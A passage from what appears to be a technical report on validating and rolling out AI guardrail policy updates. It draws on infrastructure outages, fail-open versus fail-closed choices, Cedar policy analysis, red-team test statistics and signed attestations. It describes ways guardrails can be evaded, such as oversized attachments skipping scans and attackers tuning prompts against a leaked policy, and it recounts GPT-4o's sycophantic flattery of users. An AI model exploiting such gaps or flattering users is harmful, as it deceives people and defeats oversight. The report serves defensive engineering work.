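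On July 19, the company sent out a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. The validator passed the rule because the definition listed 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the interpreter had a list of only 20, so reading the 21st went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29.

A trial run in the interpreter could have exposed the fault before release, but only if it included the sensor code that supplied the input values. The rule would have worked with a test program that supplied 21 values, as the definition specified. The trial also had to give the rule an event to examine, because the crash came when Windows next reported an event, not when the file loaded. The sample requests in step 4 therefore have to exercise every field of the policy. CrowdStrike drew similar conclusions and now tests every new rule before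 release, where it previously ran its stress test on one rule of each type. Its automated tests now put a specific value in each field. It also added a check on the customer's machine that the number of inputs matches the number the rules expect.

The same mismatch in a guardrail might not crash anything. Suppose a new version of the refund policy blocks a call if the manipulation score is at least 0.7 and the customer's account is less than a week old. Some enforcement points run older software that doesn't supply the account's age. If that software treats a missing age as failing the condition, the filter stops blocking anything, but every health check still passes. Testing the filter with a sample request that it should block would reveal the problem immediately.

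A good reason to run the test on each enforcement point is that some may still run old software. A central validator can imitate the live software only if somebody keeps a copy of every version still in use, including those on customers' machines. A local test uses whatever version is installed there. It might also catch a fault like the one on October 29, when the metadata came from two versions of the control plane.

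One argument for a separate parser is that a test with the live parser repeats its mistakes. If the live parser keeps the second of two thresholds when it shouldn't, the isolated copy will too, and both will produce the same wrong value. The known answers in step 4 should therefore come from people who have read the approved policy, never from the saved output of a policy run. A team can also run an independent parser earlier, in the test pipeline, and investigate any file that the two parsers read differently.

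### Faults that pass a load check

A check that takes seconds can try only a small number of requests. If a fault affects a share *p* of all requests, then *n* randomly chosen samples include at least one affected request with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Fifty samples have about a 39% chance of finding a fault that affects one request in a hundred, and about a 5% chance if it affects one in a thousand. A 95% chance of finding the rarer fault requires about 3,000 samples. If a language model has to read every request, each sample could plausibly take two seconds. Running 3,000 of them one after another would then take 100 minutes, and every server would repeat the same work, so tests of that size belong in the pipeline.

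Delayed faults are harder to deal with. If a fault appears *d* minutes after a server loads a policy, and the rollout reaches its last stage in fewer than *d* minutes, every site has the bad policy before anyone sees the first symptom. A 10-minute rollout can't catch a fault that takes 15 minutes to appear, but a 45-minute rollout could. Microsoft made faults appear sooner by having each server finish all processing before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues say that incompatible metadata is now detected within 10 seconds at every stage.

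Some faults appear only under real traffic, which Food Taster doesn't have. It may not have caught the bug behind the October 29 outage if that bug depended on customers' requests still using the old files. CrowdStrike's fault stayed hidden for five months, through several successful releases, until one rule used the 21st field. A policy that passes its load check therefore still needs a gradual rollout, with waits long enough for ordinary traffic to reach the new rules. For the refund filter, the wait could be a month, because fraudulent refunds might not show up until someone reconciles the accounts.

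The most serious gap is that a policy can load perfectly and still be unsafe. The failures at Microsoft and CrowdStrike were crashes, which software can detect without information about what a policy is for. Food Taster can show that a customer's new firewall rules won't break the server, but not whether the customer meant to delete half the rules. The threshold change from 0.7 to 0.9 would pass the first three steps of the load procedure if someone had approved it. It would fail the fourth only if the samples included a refund request that scored between the two thresholds, such as the one at 0.82 that the old policy blocked.

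The company then has to decide where to store those samples. If they are in the policy bundle, the engineer who changes the threshold can change the expected answer in the same edit. Building them into the loader prevents this, but every legitimate loosening then needs a software release, and the company loses the speed that led it to treat policy as data. A reasonable compromise is to build only a few outer limits into the loader, such as a maximum threshold of 0.95 and a rule that the refund tool must always have a filter. The loader would refuse any policy outside these limits, whoever had approved it. For changes within the limits, it would still need evidence from elsewhere that they are safe.

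## What the system should do when a check fails or cannot run

When the loader rejects version 42 of the refund policy, the filter keeps using version 41. That works when the check runs and finds a fault. Sometimes the check can't run because the program that performs it has crashed or is too slow to answer. The right response then depends on whether that program checks policy updates or live requests.

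If the validator for policy updates is down, the gate fails closed, so no new policy can take effect until somebody repairs the validator. The filter fails stale, which means it still screens every request with the old policy, and customers notice nothing. A 40-minute outage delays an engineer's edit by 40 minutes. Letting the update through unchecked would be a bypass, and a short delay rarely justifies one.

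If the refund filter itself is down, the system must either refuse each incoming request or serve it unfiltered. A saved policy doesn't help unless working software can apply it.

A bad update can also crash the software meant to apply it, as happened at Google and Cloudflare in 2025. Each company lost the enforcement point as well as the update.

### What a guardrail outage costs

A guardrail that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 10,000 requests a minute, about 430,000 requests arrive while it is down, and the system must either refuse them all or serve them all without the guardrail.

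Suppose that the guardrail would rightly have blocked a share *h* of those requests. Failing open serves the harmful share, and failing closed refuses the legitimate share, 1 − *h*. If serving a harmful request costs *H* and refusing a legitimate one costs *R*, failing closed is cheaper when

*hH* > (1 − *h*)*R*, or equivalently *H*/*R* > (1 − *h*)/*h*.

If one request in a thousand is harmful, failing open serves about 430 harmful requests that month, and failing closed turns away more than 431,000 legitimate ones. Failing closed is worth it only if serving a harmful request does at least 999 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. A fraudulent $500 refund probably meets that threshold, especially since an honest customer's refund can wait in a queue until the filter is back, but a rude answer from a chatbot probably doesn't. A more reliable guardrail reduces the harm under either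 policy but doesn't change which one is better, because the threshold doesn't depend on how long the outage lasts.

The formula has two weaknesses. It needs the value of *h* during an outage, which may be much higher than usual if attackers notice that the guardrail is down or can bring it down themselves. It also gives little guidance on rare, very serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, because nobody can estimate *h* or *H* well enough.

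Failing closed causes more downtime when a request has to pass several guardrails. If three guardrails fail independently and each is available 99.9% of the time, at least one is down for about 129 minutes a month. Adding a backup helps far more than debating the right failure mode. Two independent copies of one guardrail, either of which can run the check, are both down for only about 2.6 seconds a month. But copies that load the same policy aren't independent, because a policy that crashes one will crash the other.

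### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Service Control, the program that failed at Google, checks whether each request to the company's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Its new quota-checking code could not handle a policy with blank fields, and the regional rollout had never run that code. Ventrata, an affected company, copied Google's full report, including the timeline, into its status notice, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

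At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, the faulty policy entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a "red-button". It was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and was fully rolled out within 40. The switch disabled the part of Service Control that was reading the faulty policy, so in effect Google recovered by manually making one check fail open.

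Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded a database by all accessing it at once, and a full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Service Control lacked the usual remedy, randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits longer after every failed attempt and adds a random delay so that the copies don't all retry together. A guardrail that fails closed needs the same protection, since thousands of agents may retry their refused actions as soon as it comes back. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025) reports that knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m. and that OpenAI and Shopify were among the companies affected.

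Google's public status service was also down, so Google took about an hour to send customers a first notice. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that monitoring too. An alarm that reports when a guardrail has stopped working should therefore run on separate infrastructure from the guardrail.

After the recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy pushes until it could repair the system. It also made several longer-term commitments:

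- Google will split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that a broken check no longer stops requests.
- Data that Google copies worldwide will spread in steps, with time to detect faults, even where the business needs it everywhere almost at once.
- Changes to critical programs will start disabled behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few regions and projects at a time. Google said that a flag would have exposed this fault in staging.
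- Engineers will improve testing and error handling, add randomised backoff, and keep monitoring and customer communication running during an outage.

Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, because the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their limits for an hour. It would be a bad choice for authorisation, where it could let strangers read private data. Google's management system handles both, and the company did not specify which checks its promise to fail open covers.

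Unless developers decide how a check should fail, the result depends on accidents in the code. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) describes identical requests that timed out, returned server errors or succeeded, depending on the region. Requests to Spotify consistently returned "unauthorized" errors, from which ThousandEyes inferred that some copies of Service Control had not crashed on the blank fields and had treated them as granting no permissions. Google's report mentions only crashes, so this is an outsider's guess. If it is right, the same bad policy made some copies crash and others deny every request.

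### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's bot classifier scores each request so that customers can block automated traffic. It reads a "feature file" that lists the traits the model uses, which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query behind the file return many of its rows more than once. The proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, had set aside memory for 200 features. The classifier normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit.

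The two versions of the proxy then failed differently. The newer version crashed and returned error pages, so it failed closed, though nobody had decided that it should. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked many real visitors. In the refund filter, a missing score that defaulted to zero would instead let every refund through, because zero is below the threshold. The default score therefore determines whether a system fails open or closed, even if the programmer only meant to fill a gap.

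The errors began at about 11:20. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the file generated every five minutes could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped generating new files, put an earlier file in place and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06. A good file had existed throughout, and automatically returning to it could have restored most traffic in seconds rather than three hours.

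In May 2026, Cloudflare described the order of preference it has since settled on. A system should first continue on the last known good configuration. If it can't, it should fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare says its product teams have reviewed that choice for each failure case. For the November fault, the proxy would now refuse the oversized file and keep the old one. If no old file were available, it would let traffic through. Cloudflare had also said it would likely let customers of some services choose between failing open and failing closed in certain cases. That is sensible, since a news site and a ticket shop may disagree about whether an hour without bot detection is acceptable.

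### Refuse or serve unguarded?

Infrastructure operators tend to fail open because their main duty is to keep traffic moving. Their checks are often secondary to the service, as bot scores are to a website, and failing closed would let an outage of the check cut off customers who never asked for it. Access controls are different because a request that bypasses the check gets what the check is meant to withhold.

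On the day of the Google outage, a failure at an outside cloud provider took down Workers KV, a storage service from which many Cloudflare products read their settings. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, refused every identity-based login. Cloudflare had designed it to fail closed when it can't fetch a policy or a user's identity. Gateway, which filters employees' internet traffic, also failed closed so that traffic could not bypass customers' rules.

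For Turnstile, which checks that website visitors are human, engineers used off switches to let people through. They kept the test for bots but gave up the guarantee that each pass works only once, so an attacker might have reused a valid pass. A guardrail can often keep some of its protection when one part fails. For instance, the refund filter could keep a simple limit on the amount while the classifier is down. A fallback has to be available on the machine that needs it. The emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's WARP client didn't work that day because it also depended on Workers KV.

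Providers of AI guardrails differ on what happens by default when a check cannot run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter on Azure OpenAI is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered. The response still has the ordinary success code, and the error message appears only in the filtering results. An application that checks only the success code will therefore treat the answer as filtered. Developers who know about this can make the system fail closed by checking for the error and withholding the answer.

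Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, has a similar default. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't offered in the region. In a region without Model Armor, requests go unscreened for as long as the customer sends them there, not just during an outage. But if the region has Model Armor and lacks the customer's template, the request fails.

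LiteLLM, a gateway that passes applications' requests to models, can also call Model Armor, and it blocks by default when Model Armor can't scan an attachment. A scan can fail for reasons such as a file being over 4 MB or data that won't decode. If files over 4 MB passed unscanned, an attacker could get a harmful document through by padding it, without waiting for an outage. The guardrail should therefore always fail closed when the requester can cause the failure, even if it fails open in a genuine outage.

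The case for failing closed is stronger for agents, because an action may be impossible to undo. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. When the classifier can't evaluate an action, auto mode blocks it "for safety". Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, skip the classifier and should keep working without it, which limits the disruption.

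If auto mode isn't available when a session starts, Claude Code falls back to asking the user before most actions. A person is a natural backup but may be a weaker one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. People also get tired of approving requests, and they would get many more of them during a guardrail outage.

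The system should also tell the agent why it refused an action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar reviewer in the coding agent Codex, Codex separates timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe. Without that distinction, the agent might abandon a harmless task, and the security team would count outages as attacks. Codex can also abort the agent's turn if it keeps trying to get actions approved.

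### When the old policy is no longer good enough

Failing stale is usually the best first response to a bad update because it avoids the choice between refusing requests and serving them unguarded, but it relies on the old policy still being adequate. Suppose attackers discover a message that wins fraudulent refunds and has a manipulation score of about 0.6. The security team lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, but the validator is down, so every enforcement point stays at 0.7. All the health checks still pass. If the attackers obtain ten refunds of $80 a minute, each hour of waiting costs $48,000.

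Updates that tighten the policy should not skip the validator, even when they are urgent. An update meant to protect can still break the system, as Cloudflare's did in both November and December 2025. A tightening can also block every legitimate request. The loader can't rely on a "tightening" label either, because someone trying to avoid the check could attach it to any update.

A better answer is to prepare and test a stricter policy in advance. For refunds, it might send every request to a person or turn off the refund tool. The team stores the policy on every enforcement point with the evidence that it passed its tests. In an emergency, the loader only has to confirm the digest and the evidence, which it can do while the validator is down. The policy will be crude and annoy customers, but it gives the team time to repair the validator and test the precise fix.

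Policies can also carry an expiry time, after which the enforcement point switches to the stricter version. The right period depends on how fast the threat changes. If it is too short, every long validator outage causes a loss of service, and if it is too long, the expiry does nothing about the $48,000 an hour. The system should therefore also send an immediate alert when the loader rejects a change that tightens a policy, both to the person who wrote the change and to whoever can switch on the stricter version.

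Old settings can also fail because something around them changes. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with its control plane and kept running, as Google had designed it to. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces the company's explanation that a change to the network's layout then left its stored map out of date, and it began to lose traffic. Google calls this "failing open", but in this report's terms the network failed stale. An agent would face a similar problem if a new tool went live while the tool permissions were stuck on an old version. If the old policy allows anything it doesn't mention, the new tool is unrestricted. A policy that refuses unknown tools avoids this, and so does a rule that no new tools go live while policy updates are blocked.

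### Choices for different guardrails

The table gives a starting point for each kind of guardrail. In every row, a failed or unchecked update leaves the last known good policy in force, so the second column applies only when the guardrail itself can't run or when an enforcement point starts up without a valid policy.

| Guardrail | If it can't run | If an urgent tightening can't load |
|---|---|---|
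| Filter for rude or off-topic chat | Fail open, record the unfiltered answers and scan them later | Wait for the validator |
| Classifier for severe misuse, such as weapons instructions | Use an independent backup, otherwise fail closed | Refuse the whole topic |
| Filter for personal data in answers | Fail closed if the model can reach private records, otherwise fail open | Cut off access to the records |
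| System prompt | Fail closed, because the model would run without the company's instructions | Switch to a shorter, stricter prompt |
| Scan of attachments | Fail closed, because the sender can cause the failure | Refuse attachments |
| Check on an agent's read-only actions | Allow reads of ordinary files, refuse passwords and private records | Restrict reads to a short list |
| Check on changes that are easy to undo | Ask a person | Ask a person about every change |
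| Check on payments, deletions and outgoing messages | Fail closed and queue the action | Turn the tool off |
| Routing rule that picks cases for careful review | Send everything to careful review, and queue or refuse what it can't handle | Send everything to careful review |

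## What the validation of a guardrail change must test

An unavoidable check achieves little if it can't detect an unsafe policy. When a team raises a refund filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, it can examine the policy file's structure, work out what the new rule allows that the old one blocked, and test how the whole system behaves. Structural checks give definite answers in milliseconds but reveal the least about safety. The team learns the most from behaviour tests, which can take hours and never give certainty.

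### Structure

The loader's strict parsing, described earlier, is a structural check. It accepts the new threshold because 0.9 is within the permitted range.

The check can do more for tool permissions, which refer to things outside the file. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for access rules. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that compares each policy with a schema, which lists the application's users, actions and resources and their attributes. The validator rejects a rule that uses an attribute missing from the schema, and it warns about some rules that can never apply. AWS also uses Cedar to control agents' tools, and it generates the schema from the tools' descriptions. If somebody renames the refund tool, a rule that still forbids the old name fails its next validation. A more lenient system would accept the rule even though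 it no longer forbade anything.

### Comparing what two policies allow

The next check is for any request that the new policy allows and the old one blocked. For the refund filter, these are the calls that score from 0.7 up to 0.9.

Most rules also have conditions and exceptions, which people easily misread. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items, which could not get the discount before, now can.

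A program can find such cases by translating each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Call the formulas *O* for the old policy and *N* for the new one. The program passes *N* ∧ ¬*O* ("the new policy allows it and the old one does not") to a solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Any values it finds describe a concrete request, such as the order of 73 items. Swapping *N* and *O* reveals whether the new policy blocks anything that the old one allowed. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* names the four possible results:

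| Newly allows some requests | Newly blocks some requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

The proof covers every possible request, including those that nobody thought to test. In one of AWS's examples, a developer splits a photo-sharing rule into three shorter ones that seem to mean the same thing. The comparison shows that the new rules are less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. A test suite would have caught this only if it included an owner with a private photo.

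This works because Cedar's designers left out general loops and stored state, either of which would make policies much harder to analyse. Cutler and colleagues measured an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve a question, which is fast enough for a gate.

AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, analyses the whole policy set when somebody attaches it, and refuses the change if it finds certain logical errors, such as conflicting rules. A gate shouldn't refuse every loosening, since loosening is often the purpose of an update. It could require a second reviewer for any result of "more permissive" or "incomparable", and show both reviewers the request that the solver found. An author couldn't avoid the second review by describing a loosening as a tightening, because the program works out the direction of the change itself.

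Comparing each update only with its predecessor can miss a large change made in small steps. Ten updates that each raise the threshold by 0.02 would take it from 0.7 to 0.9, and each would look minor. To catch this, a team can also compare each update with a fixed outer limit. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system for generating Cedar policies with a language model, points out that many requirements can be written as Cedar policies. The limit could be a policy that allows no refund above $500, and the gate would refuse any update that allowed anything beyond that limit.

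### Why this fails for prompts and classifiers

A system prompt doesn't translate directly into a formula the way an explicit rule does, because what it allows depends on how a model with billions of parameters responds to it. Pal and colleagues consider it infeasible to list the messages that an agent should accept or refuse, since people can phrase a request in effectively unlimited ways. Comparing the old and new prompts isn't enough to show what a change will do. Deleting a prohibition may change nothing if the model refuses such requests anyway, and adding a sentence about style can affect much more than the style of the responses.

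AWS partly works around this by having a language model translate a plain-English rule into Cedar, which the validator and solver then check. This works for "no refunds above $500", because the refund call contains the amount. It wouldn't work for "do not give medical advice", because no field in a request records whether the answer is medical advice.

The comparison is similarly limited for the refund filter because it covers the rule but not the classifier that produces the score. It can show that a call scoring 0.82 will now pass, but not which messages score 0.82. If the team retrains the classifier and leaves the threshold at 0.7, the comparison returns "equivalent", even though the filter may now block different calls. A new classifier therefore needs the same behaviour tests as a new policy.

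### Testing behaviour

In a behaviour test, the team runs requests with known right answers through the system and counts both kinds of error: the harmful requests it allows and the harmless ones it blocks. The test must include harmless requests because a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score on harmful ones alone.

The test should cover the whole system, because a change's effect can depend on the other parts. An attack that gets past the filter may still fail if the agent refuses it, and a prompt edit may interact badly with another edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such an edit, though it harmed quality rather than safety. To make its coding agent less wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks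 of tests showed no harm, and the line went live on April 16, 2026. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It reverted the edit on April 20.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to that prompt. It has also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable. Detecting a small drop requires many test tasks. If a prompt edit lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%, a team needs roughly 2,900 tasks under each prompt for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Running the same tasks under both prompts usually reduces that number.

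Tests of this size belong in the pipeline, and the loader needs signed proof of their results.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose that each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

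If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05 (about −3). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal treatment of this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, a rate that would mean 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

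A test run with no harmful answers is much better evidence about common faults than about rare ones. Kaur considers how far such a run of 520 prompts supports the claim that a change has halved the rate of harmful answers. If the old rate was 1%, the run is about 14 times as likely when the claim is true as when nothing has changed. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so it is very weak evidence for the claim.

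Better-aimed tests can help more than additional ones. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that test for a once-in-a-thousand harm without producing it. A campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems can't help tell them apart, however high its success rate.

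The update to the refund filter can change the results only of attacks that score between 0.7 and 0.9, so those are the useful tests. Suppose a test of 3,000 attacks produces no fraudulent refund, but only 12 of the attacks fall in that range, and the agent itself refused all 12. Those 12 results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% among such attacks, so it would be very misleading to report only that 3,000 attacks produced no failures.

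Repeating a test until it passes also makes the result unreliable. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so engineers have an innocent reason to rerun a failed suite. But a policy with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a suite, so an engineer who runs the suite 14 times has a better than even chance of at least one clean run. The gate should therefore count every run, not just the last.

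### Why attackers break the calculation

The bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real traffic. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs are not always independent. The test requests may not be independent either, since 3,000 rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent test than to 3,000.

Attackers deliberately break the second assumption. They search for a message that works, then send it repeatedly and share it. A flaw that affects one possible message in ten million would probably never appear in a test, yet it could account for most of next week's fraud. The figure of 1,000 failures in a million therefore applies only to ordinary customers.

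Pal and colleagues measured part of this difference. On their fixed test set, the best version of Uber's guardrail blocked 97.0% of attacks. They then had several language models attack it, allowing them more turns to retry after a failed first attempt. When the attackers had the exact list of allowed intents, the guardrail blocked just over 85% of the attacks from the most capable model. It blocked at least 90% in the other scenarios. A determined human attacker might do better, because the models' own safety training made them refuse to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks.

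The policy text helped the attackers most, and knowing which model ran the guardrail gave them no further advantage. Publishing a policy so that outsiders can check it, as xAI did with Grok's prompts, may therefore also help attackers. Pal and colleagues consider a leak of the list unlikely, but a team could assume it has leaked and test against attackers who have read the new policy.

### Uber's tests for a new policy

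At Uber, the edited clone of a policy must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. The tests use three sets of messages. The golden set contains clear cases that no version should get wrong, the adversarial set contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the production set comes from live traffic.

Uber keeps the messages that prompted an edit separate from those that test it. It also keeps near-duplicates and variants of one attack on the same side of that split. Otherwise, an engineer could add a rule for one reported message, test it on a slightly different copy, and wrongly conclude that the general problem was fixed.

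Live messages don't come with correct labels, so Uber has a stronger model judge them without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two differ and a sample of those where they agree. A separate program can suggest edits, but it can't change the labels, approve its own suggestions or alter the live policy.

A clone that passes these tests and a human review goes into shadow mode, where its decisions on real calls are logged but not enforced. AWS offers a similar log-only setting for agents' tool permissions. For the refund filter, shadow mode would produce a list of calls that the old threshold of 0.7 blocks and the new one of 0.9 would allow. People can then read the list and count the attacks. The test lets through no extra fraud because the old threshold stays in force. But shadow mode can't show what the agent would have done after the filter let a call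 through, or how attackers would adapt to the new threshold, because they still face the old one.

Limited enforcement can show both, but it exposes some customers to the new policy and is slow. If the agent makes 10,000 refund calls a day and 1% of them fall under the new threshold, the team needs 30 days to observe 3,000 such calls. If the rollout reveals a problem, Uber stops it and keeps or restores the old policy.

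The paper's measurements come mostly from PAGE, a largely synthetic benchmark of messages to and from four kinds of agent. The round of rewording described earlier cut wrong approvals from 9.9% to 4.7% and hardly changed the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail blocked, which was 3.6% afterwards. The researchers had reworded the list after studying errors on those same messages, so the drop in wrong approvals might not have carried over to new ones. When they tested each version on messages not used to write it, wrong approvals still fell from 11.0% to 4.8%.

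Adding a list of blocked intents to the reworded list reduced wrong approvals to 2.0%, but it more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked, to 8.2%. A reviewer reading the text would have seen only that the rules had become stricter, and it took tests with harmless messages to reveal the increase in wrongly blocked ones.

These tests judged individual messages and did not run the agents' tools, so they did not test the whole system. For live traffic, Uber reports that the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of bad ones, but it does not explain how it measured these rates. The paper also gives no count of the updates each stage stopped. The paper provides good evidence that the policy improved, but weaker evidence that the process catches bad updates.

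### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update retrained the model rather than changing a policy, but it shows that a change can pass every required test and still be unsafe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had run its usual tests, including automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the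 expense of honesty or their interests. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it.

The accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a specific concern to act on. It could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

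The A/B test was badly suited to detecting this fault. OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the flattery. The A/B test also judged the model partly by whether users liked it, so flattery improved its results. The refund filter has the same problem, because a threshold of 0.9 would please dishonest customers as well as honest ones.

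After complaints from users, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was itself an urgent policy update, and OpenAI did not describe how it tested the change. The restored model was not a safe baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the recent versions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

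Nobody bypassed a check, so a gate at the enforcement point would have accepted this update, just as Azure's health checks passed the configuration that later crashed its servers. OpenAI needed a new test and a different rule for stopping a launch. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

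In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message, so the company also tests models on conversations chosen to be difficult. The right answer can still be uncertain, since clinicians who rated the models' responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

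The promise to let testers' judgment block a launch is the hardest part to build into a gate, because a tester's doubt can't be measured against a passing score. One solution is to record an objection from a designated tester as a failed test. The update would then stay blocked until a named person resolved the objection in writing, even if the A/B results were good.

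## Signed evidence that a policy passed its checks

A behaviour test that would catch a bad threshold can take hours, but an enforcement point should load a new policy within seconds. The company can instead test the policy once in the pipeline, sign a record of the result, and have every enforcement point verify that record. If a thousand servers each ran the 100-minute test from the earlier example, they would use about 1,700 machine-hours, whereas each server can verify a signature in less than a millisecond.

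Software suppliers have the same problem, because the people who install a package can't rebuild and retest it each time. The formats suppliers have developed for signed evidence also work for policy bundles, with some additions.

### From a digest to an attestation

SHA-256, a common function for computing digests, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a threshold in the file from 0.7 to 0.9 changes about half of those bits. A sound digest function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same digest.

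The loader also needs the approved digest in a form that people with write access to the policy store can't alter, and a digital signature provides this. The signer keeps a private key secret, and every enforcement point holds the matching public key. The signer's software computes a signature from the digest and the private key. The loader computes the bundle's digest itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The signature can accompany the bundle because nobody can make a valid one for a changed bundle without the private key.

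A signature on a bare digest doesn't record what the signer meant by it. A reviewer may have read the change, or may only have confirmed that the tests ran. An attestation removes the ambiguity by putting the digest inside a statement and signing the whole statement. In the widely used format from in-toto, a project for securing software supply chains, the statement has a subject (the file's name and digest), a type that identifies the kind of claim, and the claim itself. For version 42 of the refund policy, the test system could sign a statement like this:

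| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Refund policy bundle, version 42, and its digest |
| Type of claim | Guardrail test result |
| Tests | Known attacks: passed. Legitimate refunds: passed |
| Tested with | The exact versions of the agent's model and the manipulation classifier |
| Target | Refund agent, production |
| Expiry | Seven days after the tests |

### What the supply-chain schemes add

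In-toto also links the steps that produce a file. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and the keys that may sign for each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the digests of the files that went in and came out. Suppose the test system checks a policy file with a threshold of 0.9, and somebody changes it to 0.95 before the build job packs it. Both the test system and the build job would produce valid signatures, but verification would fail because the file that went into the build job would have a different digest from the one tested. A guardrail team can avoid this gap more simply by packing the bundle first and testing the packed version, so that all the evidence refers to one digest.

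SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for grading how well a supplier protects its software from tampering. Its central element is provenance, a signed record of which system built a file, from which source and with which settings. The current version, 1.2, adds a Source Track for threats in writing, reviewing and managing source code (SLSA, 2025). For a policy, provenance can show that the bundle came from the reviewed repository and not from someone's laptop.

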